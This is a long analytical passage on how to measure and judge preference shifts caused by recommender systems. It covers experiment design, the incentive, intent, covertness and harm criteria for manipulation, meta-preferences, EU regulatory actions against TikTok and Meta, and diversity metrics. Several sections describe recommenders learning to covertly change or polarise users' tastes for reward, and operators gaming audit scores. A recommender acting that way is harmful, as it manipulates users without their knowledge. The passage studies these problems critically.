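Members may instead have remembered their guess and rated the film to match. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 guesses about films that members had rated at least 30 days earlier but then reported as unseen. These guesses couldn't have influenced the old ratings, yet they still had a correlation of 0.67 with them. The recommenders did as well or slightly better on these films, which were older and had far more ratings for the software to learn from.

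The same 238 cases show a weakness of self-report. In each, a member said they hadn't seen a film they had already rated, typically about four years earlier. In another 202 cases, a member said they hadn't seen a film and then rated it within half an hour, too soon to have watched it. People may know their tastes better than their viewing history, or they may answer homepage questions carelessly.

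### Noise, bias and the size of an experiment

To see how consistent ratings are, Chen and colleagues looked at 1,444 cases where a member had rated the same film twice, typically three years apart. The two ratings were identical 49% of the time and had a correlation of 0.86. For a scale on which ratings have a standard deviation of one star, that correlation implies that the change from one occasion to the next has a standard deviation of

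√(2 × (1 − 0.86)) = 0.53 stars

A half-star change in one person's rating is therefore normal, and researchers can't take it as a sign that a recommender has changed that person's taste. Some of these changes will reflect real changes in taste, since people's tastes develop over three years, so two ratings made a week apart should agree more closely.

This noise matters much less for group averages. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of δ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 16/δ² people in each group, or 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. Asking the same question beforehand and adjusting for the answers multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. If self-reports are consistent enough to give a correlation of 0.86, about 420 people per group would be enough to detect the same effect.

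Adding participants does not remove an error that the treatment causes. If a displayed prediction makes people report an extra third of a star, a study with a million participants will only measure that third of a star more precisely. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking their questions away from the recommender, after some time has passed, and on a different scale from the one the site uses.

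Experiments should also ask both groups about the same items. In the MovieLens data, members later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. People mostly rate what they choose to watch, and recommendations affect that choice. Comparing the average ratings each group gave to what it watched would therefore mix a change in taste with a change in selection. The Spotify comparison of listeners who had streamed something had a similar problem.

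The people who answer are also unusual. MovieLens displayed its question about three million times, and members didn't answer 98.8% of the time. The 551 ratings came from 277 of the 22,382 members who saw the question. The members' advantage remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for which guesses led to a rating, but the adjustment can't show how well people who ignored the question know their own tastes. Adomavicius and colleagues used paid participants, and everyone in the Facebook and X experiments had agreed to take part. People who worry about manipulation may be more or less likely than others to participate.

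### Short trials and long use

People use recommenders for years, whereas these experiments lasted between one session and a few months. Longer exposure could produce larger effects, but they can't be estimated by multiplying the short-term effect. If the two-point change that Piccardi and colleagues measured over ten days continued at the same rate for a year, feelings towards the other party would move by 73 points on a 100-point scale, which is implausible. The effect must level off, or fade as people get used to a new feed, but a ten-day experiment can't show when this happens or how large the effect becomes first.

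Experiments on individuals also leave out effects that spread through other people. Piccardi and colleagues changed what their participants saw, but the participants' friends saw the usual feed, and politicians and activists had no reason to write differently for about a thousand readers. If X ranked hostile posts lower for everybody, fewer people might write them. A platform-wide change could then have a larger effect than the experiment suggests.

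The experiments with the best samples measured political attitudes, which are not the same as content preferences. Someone can come to dislike a party more while losing interest in political videos, or develop a taste for political comedy without changing her opinions. The X experiments therefore can't show whether a recommender makes people fonder of the kind of content it promotes, the change Carroll and colleagues try to estimate. The anchoring and music experiments come closer because they measure liking, but only for one episode, joke or song at a time. A viewer can give a baking video an extra third of a star because of the rating shown beside it without becoming fonder of baking videos in general.

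## When a shift in preferences counts as manipulation

Even if an experiment avoided all these problems and proved that a recommender had made people like something more, it wouldn't show that the recommender had manipulated them. A woman might rate her interest in opera at 2 out of 7 before taking a course on it and 6 afterwards. The course changed her preferences a lot, but it didn't manipulate her, because she paid for it in order to develop that interest.

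Suppose a streaming service produces the same shift in another listener. The service pays lower royalties on old opera recordings, so its operator trains the recommender to cut royalty costs over the coming year. The recommender learns to slip arias into the playlists of people who are likely to start liking them. Both listeners go from 2 to 6, and any measure of how far their tastes moved could give them the same score. If the service did something wrong, the wrong was in how and why it changed the listener's tastes.

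### Incentives and intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al.) discusses four criteria for manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but doesn't combine them into its own definition. Each criterion requires different evidence.

A recommender has an incentive to change a user if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. An incentive to control the listener's taste exists if a path runs from the decisions to the reward through her taste:

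playlist → taste for opera → next month's listening → royalties saved

If training rewarded only tonight's savings, there would be no path through next month's listening.

To draw the diagram for a real service, a researcher would need to know the training objective, how far ahead it counts rewards, and what data the system learned from. The data matters because a system can learn manipulative behaviour from examples in it, whatever the objective. Carroll and colleagues add that a company could create pressure towards long-term rewards without writing it into the objective, by repeatedly retraining and adjusting a recommender trained for short-term rewards and keeping the versions that earn the most. The diagram can also be ambiguous because a person's beliefs and preferences aren't always easy to separate.

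A system may have an incentive without acting on it, for example because it had too little data or training to discover that arias change people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider intent separately. They say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition doesn't imply that the system has a mind or relieve its designers of responsibility.

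Under Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is the hardest of these conditions to check in a recommender, because many recommenders contain no readable model of the effects of their actions.

Kenton and colleagues take another approach, testing whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could build a simulation in which arias no longer change anyone's taste, retrain the streaming service's recommender there, and see whether it still recommends arias. If it stopped, its earlier recommendations probably depended on the change in taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation included a similar comparison. Their recommender learned to polarise partisan users but not the centrist, on whom the strategy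 wouldn't have worked. For a real service, the test is reliable only to the extent that the simulation represents its users accurately.

### Covertness and harm

The opera teacher intends to win students over, and she has an incentive to do so because they may enrol again. Her course differs from the streaming service mainly in covertness, because her students know what she is trying to do.

Covertness is hard to measure by asking users whether they know how a recommender is trying to influence them, because they may be wrong and some will say yes to whatever the researcher suggests. Carroll and colleagues propose using how poorly people understand the system as a proxy. For example, a researcher could ask listeners to predict how their playlists would change if they skipped every aria, then check their predictions. By this standard, most recommenders might count as covert, including harmless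 ones, because even their designers don't fully understand them.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't agree. Coercion is a poor fit for recommenders. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as leaving someone with a single acceptable option, but a listener who notices a music service pushing arias on her and resents it can usually cancel her subscription.

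Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin take the opposite view in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). They argue that someone can be aware of manipulation, and even understand how it works, without escaping it. A gambler may know that a slot machine's near misses are designed to keep him playing, and still keep playing. If they are right, a notice explaining how a feed works would not by itself make the feed's influence acceptable.

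Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires an estimate of what would have happened without the action, which the random-recommender baseline is meant to provide for preferences. It also requires a judgement about what makes her better off. If a reader would have become more partisan without the recommender, someone still has to decide whether keeping her moderate was a benefit.

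Manipulation may not always be harmful. Changing the default on an organ donation form can greatly increase registrations, partly because people don't bother to opt out. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

### Why a significant change isn't enough

The simplest way to avoid these judgements is to count any significant change from a user's initial state as harmful, but that would include even the opera course. Carroll and colleagues criticize Zhu and colleagues on this point, arguing that many changes are good for people.

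Carroll and colleagues point out that people want some systems to influence them on purpose. A narrower rule that counted only intentional influence as manipulation would therefore still include too much. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises has to change what students know and believe to be useful. A user could also ask a video recommender to get her interested in maths, and would have reason to complain if it didn't change her tastes.

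Leaving intent out causes a different problem, because accidents can then count as manipulation. Recommenders sometimes try items at random to see how people respond. Suppose one shows a dieting video to someone with an eating disorder, who watches it to the end and feels worse. The influence was covert and harmful, and the extra viewing earned the system a reward. But if the choice was random and the system never repeats it, Carroll and colleagues would hesitate to call it manipulation, because it was accidental. A record of many such choices for many vulnerable users would be much stronger evidence of manipulation.

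The public evidence about working recommenders doesn't meet all four criteria. Carroll and colleagues note that companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings, which suggests that recommenders had learned to exploit such posts. But their spread also depends on what people write and share. Outsiders would need access to the systems to separate these causes, and companies have little reason to allow research that could embarrass them. For example, when Twitter published parts of its algorithm, it left out the model weights, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important part for auditing manipulation.

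### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that no remedy based only on cause and effect can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. The operator also has to know the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. They distinguish four cases:

| | User likes the content | User dislikes the content |
|---|---|---|
| **User likes having this preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
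| **User dislikes having this preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A person can have a guilty pleasure, such as a film they enjoy but wish they didn't, or a guilty hatred, such as a dislike of exercise that they dislike in themselves.

Suppose two people use the same video site. At first, 10% of what each watches is about running, 50% is comedy and 40% is news. Six months later, running makes up 50%, comedy 30% and news 20%. An experiment has established that the recommender caused the change, and both people now say they love running videos. The first had wanted for years to get fit and is delighted. The second is recovering from compulsive exercise and had hoped to lose interest in running.

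The total variation distance is 0.4 for both viewers, and their entropy has risen from 0.94 to 1.03, so a diversity measure would record a slight improvement. An estimate of their preferences would also give the same result for both. The viewers differ only in their wishes about their own tastes. The first now has a righteous pleasure, a taste he wants to have, while the second has a guilty pleasure, a taste he would rather not have.

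Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that preserved his current tastes would keep him from acquiring the taste he wants. Ashton and Franklin consider this a fault too, since it could trap users in a state they don't like.

People may care about how their preferences change as well as what they end up preferring. The first viewer might be happy to come to like running videos, but object if the site caused this by hiding everything else. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it.

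### Problems with asking

To ask for consent, the operator must first predict how a recommendation will change someone, and such predictions can be badly wrong. A site also can't interrupt people before every video, so it would have to ask about broad categories. A category such as running videos would include both beginners' advice, which the recovering viewer might find harmless, and extreme training diaries, which he wouldn't.

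The answers may be as unreliable as other self-reports, and Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that the wording of a question can affect them. The problem may be worse for meta-preferences, because people can feel they ought to disapprove of their own tastes. A viewer who enjoys reality television might tell a survey that she wishes she didn't, yet be annoyed if the site stopped recommending it.

Whether a shift counts as manipulation can also depend on when users are asked about it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and that services could also ask users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. Suppose 20 of 100 listeners say in advance that they would like to become opera fans. The streaming service turns all 100 into fans, and 90 of them then say they are glad. Going by the advance answers, the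 service gave 80 people a taste they hadn't asked for, but only 10 have a complaint afterwards. When first asked, the listeners didn't know what opera would mean to them, and by the time they were asked again, the service may have altered their judgement.

Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change that wish too. But they admit that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their permission. They don't know how easy this would be.

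A steady supply of videos that present punishing exercise as admirable could persuade the recovering runner that his old habit was a virtue. He would then approve of his taste for running videos and consent to more of them. If the operator rewarded the recommender for changes that users approve of, the recommender would have an incentive to increase their approval, and the path in the causal diagram would run through their meta-preferences. Using only the wishes people expressed before they joined would avoid this, but would also ignore any later change of mind that was their own.

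Some wishes also conflict with other interests. If a person wants to spend half as much time on Facebook, Meta would lose advertising revenue by helping them do so. Carroll and colleagues add that respecting certain meta-preferences may be unethical, which would presumably include a user's wish to become more hostile to an ethnic minority. Meta-preferences can therefore help identify unwelcome changes, but they can't replace evidence about what caused a change or a judgement about whether it is harmful.

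### The ban on manipulation in the EU's AI Act

European law has its own test. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator has to show that

- the system uses such a technique;
- the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
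- it causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken; and
- the result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published the same month, a practice is prohibited only if it meets all the conditions. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

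The article overlaps only partly with the four criteria. It requires harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and the techniques it covers are often covert. But an effect on behaviour can be enough even if it wasn't the aim, and under the Act's recitals a provider need not have intended the harm. The article doesn't require an incentive either, though documents showing that an operator rewarded a system for changing users could help prove the system's purpose.

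The article doesn't mention shifts in preferences. In the recovering runner's case, a regulator would have to show that he made a specific decision, such as training on an injured leg, that he wouldn't have made without the system. The regulator would also have to show that the system used a banned technique, and ranking videos by how long people watch them may not count as one. The baking viewer's case would fail because she wasn't harmed, however much her taste had changed.

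Content diversity isn't one of the conditions for manipulation either. Records of a narrowing feed could help a regulator describe what a system did, but neither those records nor the rise in Barrier-to-Exit on Amazon would show that the system impaired anyone's ability to decide.

### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has pursued recommenders mainly under another law, the Digital Services Act, which doesn't require it to prove manipulation. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. The law firm Slaughter and May describes this as "self-incrimination", in which platforms explain why they are dangerous and what they are doing about it, and the Commission decides whether they have done enough.

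The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. It issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to public data in October 2025 and closed the part on advertising transparency that December, as Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) recounts. In February 2026 it reached its first preliminary findings on addictive design, which covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender.

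In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It also finds that users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools. The Commission based these preliminary findings on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and replies to requests for information, as well as scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The announcement mentions neither the variety of the videos nor any change in what users like.

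TikTok called these findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. Erkul Dayanç reports in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommenders rely less on engagement.

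Lawyers have questioned parts of this approach. Isola points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (2026) that "addictive design" still lacks a precise definition. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable. Addiction also differs from a change in preferences, since someone can open an app 50 times a day while enjoying it less and less.

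### Similar videos on TikTok

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 on what it calls TikTok's "rabbit hole effect" partly concern diversity. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission says this can be harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok already takes steps to diversify recommendations, but the Commission considers them insufficient because similar videos still appear too often, according to StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok* (2026).

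The concern is repeated exposure to particular subjects, which an overall diversity score may not reflect. Suppose 20% of a teenager's feed is about weight loss, and the rest is split equally among eight other categories. The feed's entropy is 2.16, close to the maximum of 2.20 for nine categories. A gardener whose feed is 90% gardening and 10% cooking has an entropy of only 0.33, but by the Commission's reasoning, the teenager's feed is more concerning. To find out whether a change to the feed had helped her, a regulator would have to count the weight-loss videos and measure how closely they follow one another.

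The small French site Social Mag reports in *TikTok : la Commission européenne accuse l'algorithme de violer le DSA* (2026) that the European Commission analysed tens of thousands of videos with the help of psychologists. Such an analysis can show what TikTok recommends, and mental health research can show why that might be dangerous. Neither would establish that the feed gave anyone a taste for dieting videos, but the Commission can find that TikTok failed to reduce a risk without proving that.

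The Commission's proposed remedies are closer to Ashton and Franklin's argument than to a diversity target. The Commission objects that TikTok gives more weight to how long people watch than to their requests to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough. It wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations (Qazinform, *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, 2026). A teenager who watches every dieting video to the end and then presses "not interested" may have what Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. The button can't directly record a guilty pleasure, because someone who is bored with dieting videos would press it too.

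TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* (2026). The findings remain preliminary, and TikTok can reply or offer changes before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Infobae reports that the Commission had not fined TikTok under the Act as of late November.

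## How the choice of measure changes the verdict on a recommender

A company or regulator that wants to improve a recommender has to decide what counts as an improvement. The measures described so far can give opposite results, even for one viewer and three categories.

### One viewer under three recommenders

Suppose a woman's viewing on a video site is 60% comedy, 20% news and 20% music. If the site showed her random slates for a year, she would drift to 80% comedy, 10% news and 10% music. The site is choosing between three recommenders:

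- System 1 would also lead her to 80% comedy, 10% news and 10% music.
- System 2 would lead her to 20% comedy, 60% news and 20% music.
- System 3 would lead her to a third of each.

The site has also run an escape test with simulated users. Under System 1, explorers see 2.4 categories on average and reliant users see 1.2. Under System 2, explorers see 2.2 and reliant users see 2.0. Under System 3, both groups see 3.

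The table gives entropy in bits (base-2 logarithms). Her viewing starts at 1.37 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three categories.

| Measure | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of her viewing | 0.92 | 1.37 | 1.58 | System 3 |
| Total variation distance from her starting shares | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | System 1 |
| Total variation distance from her shares under random slates | 0 | 0.60 | 0.47 | System 1 |
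| Escape ratio | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | System 1 |

System 3 is the best by entropy and System 1 is the worst. But System 1 is the best by every other measure, and System 3 is the worst by the escape ratio. System 2 moves her viewing further than the others do but leaves entropy unchanged, so a researcher who checked only for falling diversity would find nothing wrong with it.

This example treats her shares as her preferences, an assumption that might not hold in a real study. But better data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because every figure in the table is already exact and the measures describe different things.

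Doing better on three of the four measures also doesn't make System 1 the right choice. If 80% of the site's videos are comedies, its distance of zero from the random-slate outcome shows only that it narrows her viewing as much as random slates from that catalogue would. Its escape ratio is high partly because it shows reliant users so little.

Using a different distance measure can change the ranking again. Carroll and colleagues average the change in value over the items that a person chooses. If the woman's value for each category equals its share of her viewing, her distance from her starting point is 0.14 per video under System 1 and 0.16 under System 2. Under System 3 it is zero, because she picks all three categories equally often and the gains for news and music cancel out the loss for comedy. System 3's distance from the random-slate outcome is also zero, for the same reason. By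 this formula, System 3 had no effect on her, even though it moved more than a quarter of her viewing.

### Different rankings for the same news recommenders

Two diversity measures can also disagree. *Do not blame it on the algorithm* (Möller, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) compared seven ways of recommending three further articles to someone reading an article in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. The study used 1,000 articles as starting points, and the seven methods included the editors' choices, a popularity list, random selection and several algorithms.

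One algorithm recommended what other readers of the same article had read. It came last by topic distance, which compares the subjects of the recommended article and the original one, but second by the entropy of the newspaper's sections. Random selection produced the largest average distance between sections but tied for fifth by entropy. An algorithm that matched readers by their full reading history came first by both topic distance and entropy.

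These rankings are less firm than they look, because the averages were close together and scores varied a lot from article to article. Möller and colleagues conclude that all seven methods gave fairly diverse recommendations and that the algorithms roughly matched the editors. Still, someone who reported only one measure could have presented the same algorithm as the narrowest of the seven or as one of the most varied, depending on which measure they chose.

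The verdict also depends on which stage of the process is measured. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which collaborative filtering made the products people viewed more diverse, on both phones and computers, but had no significant effect on the diversity of what they bought. On Bilibili, recommendations narrowed considerably on new accounts, yet the platform had the best escape scores of the three tested.

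### Adding variety as a remedy

The usual remedy for a narrow feed is to add items from other categories. According to Bengani and colleagues, recommenders typically do this near the end of the process, by reordering a list of already selected items. Reordering can't add other categories to the feed if the list contains only comedies.

Suppose the site adds enough variety that the woman ends up dividing her viewing equally among the three categories, whichever system it started with. Under System 2, her distance from her starting shares falls from 0.40 to 0.27. Under System 1, it rises from 0.20 to 0.27, and her distance from the random-slate outcome rises from 0 to 0.47. Entropy rises in both cases. It would also rise if System 2 had drawn her to news by hiding comedy from her. The site could add this variety without anyone examining the operator's incentives or what she wants.

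Variety can itself change what people like. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) ran a 12-week study with 110 people from southern Europe who didn't particularly know or like electronic music. Participants listened as usual for four weeks, received a mix of electronic music every weekday for the next four, and received no mixes for the last four. The researchers randomly assigned them to highly varied or less varied mixes, and asked throughout the study about their attitudes to the genre.

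Porcaro and colleagues report that participants became more open to electronic music and more curious about it, and attribute part of this effect to the diversity of the recommendations. Both groups heard electronic music for a month, so familiarity alone could explain any change they shared, and only the difference between the groups can show what diversity added. The researchers also paid participants, whereas users of a music service can skip anything unfamiliar.

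Most people would welcome a broader taste in music. But an operator who assumes that recommendations influence people only by becoming narrower would overlook this kind of change.

### One extra video

Even a single added item can affect what a recommender does later. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for about a week in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Each of these users therefore received at most one boosted video, compared with about 400 videos a day in a typical feed.

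Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the group with the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, its night use was still 3.6% higher.

The mix of recommendations had also changed. Over those eight weeks, the share of games in the feed was 3.9% higher than in the control group, at about 4.07% of recommendations compared with 3.92%. The share of anime was 2.5% higher, while the shares of books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% lower.

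Across all 38 categories, the published figures imply a total variation distance of about 0.004, which is one or two videos a day. But only 18% of the group with the boost received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole change, the feeds of people who saw one because of the boost changed by about 2.5% on average, or ten videos a day.

The entropy of the average feed was about 4.8 bits in both groups and differed by less than 0.001. Someone who tracked only that score would have concluded that the campaign had no lasting effect on what the platform recommended.

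The experiment only partly supports the case against relying on added variety. The platform was promoting one kind of video and wasn't trying to diversify feeds. Luo and colleagues also measured recommendations and viewing, not tastes. In their view, the campaign helped the recommender discover tastes that people already had. It showed users videos that the recommender would normally have ranked too low, and the recommender learned from their reactions.

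Luo and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most, and the change outlasted the boost. People also watched a larger share of what the platform offered in almost every category, which may mean that the recommendations became more accurate, but could also mean that the videos changed what people liked. Luo and colleagues consider the related possibility that the reminders worked as advertising, but think it unlikely to explain everything.

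Other results fit the explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned who likes celebrities. Luo and colleagues expected the largest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between user groups were not statistically significant.

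Whatever the reason, the recommender behaved differently for weeks after the platform removed the boost. Items added for variety also produce clicks and viewing times that a recommender can learn from. An operator who adds them should therefore check what the system recommends afterwards, as well as how varied the first slates were.

### Data, coverage and gaming

Measures also differ in who can use them and how easily an operator could improve a score without improving the service.

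| Measure | Data needed | Users covered | Main assumption | Way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content diversity | Items shown or consumed, with categories or features | Everyone with a record | The categories capture the differences that matter | Add items that users will ignore |
| Barrier-to-Exit | Ratings over many periods, and each item's relevance to each category | About 0.3% of Amazon's book raters | Ratings show both taste and effort | Ask for fewer ratings |
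| Escape potential | A recommender that researchers can retrain, or test accounts on a live platform | No real users directly | Simulated users explore as people would | Show less to users who don't explore |
| Shift against a baseline | Past slates and choices, ideally from varied recommenders | Potentially anyone with enough recorded choices | The choice model and the baseline are right | Keep tastes from changing, or pick a favourable baseline |
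| Experiments with direct questions | Random assignment and survey answers | People who agree to take part | Answers reflect tastes | Ask about tastes that are unlikely to change |

Content diversity covers the most users. Someone who never rates, likes or clicks on anything still receives slates, and the operator can calculate how varied those slates are. Barrier-to-Exit excludes such people, and Rystrøm points out that people who never post make up a substantial part of the internet's users.

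Simulated users don't fully solve this problem, because researchers have to model them on real people. Feng and colleagues drew their 200 users from a pool of 1,000 people with frequent interactions, so the resulting scores may not apply well to someone who opens the app twice a month.

Carroll and colleagues' method could cover more people, since it needs choices rather than ratings. But light users make few choices, so the network would have to estimate their tastes mostly from how other people behave. The method also needs the slates of items that users chose from, which outsiders rarely have. Outsiders can calculate content diversity from public records of ratings or purchases, though only for the items people consumed.

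Diversity of exposure is probably the easiest score to improve without helping anyone. System 1 could place a news report and a concert at the bottom of every slate, where the woman never scrolls. The slates would be more varied, but she would still watch 80% comedy. Diversity of consumption is harder to inflate because people have to watch the added items for the score to rise.

An operator could improve the escape ratio by making the service worse. If System 3 showed reliant users two categories instead of three, its ratio would rise from 1.0 to 1.5. Asking for ratings half as often would roughly halve people's Barrier-to-Exit scores, although the recommendations might be just as persistent.

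Carroll and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness. A recommender trained only to minimise the distance from initial preferences might hide gardening videos from someone who was about to take up gardening.

Requiring several measures at once would make an audit harder to game. Adding ignored items to System 1's slates would raise the diversity of exposure, but the diversity of consumption would stay at 0.92 bits, so an auditor could see that the added items had not changed what users consumed. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, a modest share of random items slightly lowered the escape scores, so an operator who added them to raise its diversity score could do worse on escape. An auditor would still have to decide which measure should count most when they conflict.

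### Variety as a public goal

Diversity is worth measuring even where nobody suspects manipulation. European media law treats it as a public value. In a 2007 statement that Möller and colleagues quote, the Council of Europe called pluralism and diverse media content "essential for the functioning of a democratic society". The argument is that citizens need varied sources of information to form their own opinions. Bengani and colleagues add that varied media can give more people a voice and keep large companies from dominating public debate.

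These goals concern publishers as well as readers. Bengani and colleagues describe an audit in which eleven outlets supplied 86% of the articles on Google News in Germany over six days. On Apple News, the top three sources supplied more than 45% of the stories in the section chosen by an algorithm and 24% in the section chosen by human editors, although the top three differed between the sections. A small newspaper loses readers under such a system whether or not anyone's tastes have changed, and the measures of preference would not record that loss.

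Operators also have commercial reasons to want variety. Bengani and colleagues report that Instagram avoids showing several posts in a row from the same person, and that Spotify uses variety to help people discover new music and spread listening across more artists. If a service showed only its most popular items, new creators would have little reason to join it.

The kind of variety a news recommender should offer depends on what citizens need it for. Möller and colleagues distinguish several models of democracy. In a participatory model, the media should prepare people to take part in politics, so the amount of political content matters. In a deliberative model, the aim is a fair and rational debate, so it also matters that reports are calm rather than aggressive. A procedural model puts more weight on individual rights such as privacy and freedom of expression, and therefore on how well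 the recommendations fit each reader.

In a participatory model, System 2 might be the best of the three because it raises the woman's share of news from 20% to 60%. It is also the farthest from both baselines. In a deliberative model, the verdict would depend on what kind of news it showed her, and none of the scores in the example measures that.

Entropy is a poor guide to some of these goals because it gives little weight to small categories. Suppose a newspaper's recommender gives eight main sections 12.25% of its recommendations each, and two niche sections, science and local courts, 1% each. The entropy is 3.10 bits. If the recommender drops both niche sections and splits their share equally among the others, entropy falls by only 3%, to 3.00 bits, but readers no longer see any science or court reporting.

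Möller and colleagues tested versions of their diversity measures that give more weight to rare categories. They argue that niche subjects may need to make up a larger share of recommendations than of the supply. Otherwise, a system that learns from clicks could show them a little less after each round of training, until they almost disappear.

A recommender can also offer too much variety. Möller and colleagues cite media researchers who worry that pursuing diversity for its own sake leads to an "anything goes" approach, in which urgent problems get lost among the many voices. There is no agreed ideal level of variety, and users differ in how much they enjoy. Bengani and colleagues report that in Spotify's experiments with music, personalised recommendations increased streams by 25% among listeners with narrow tastes and by 10% among those with broader tastes.

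A public broadcaster that adds news to a comedy fan's feed may well hope to change her habits, on the grounds that democracy works better when people are informed. It can say this openly and let her turn the extra news off. A diversity score could show whether the broadcaster delivered the mix it promised.
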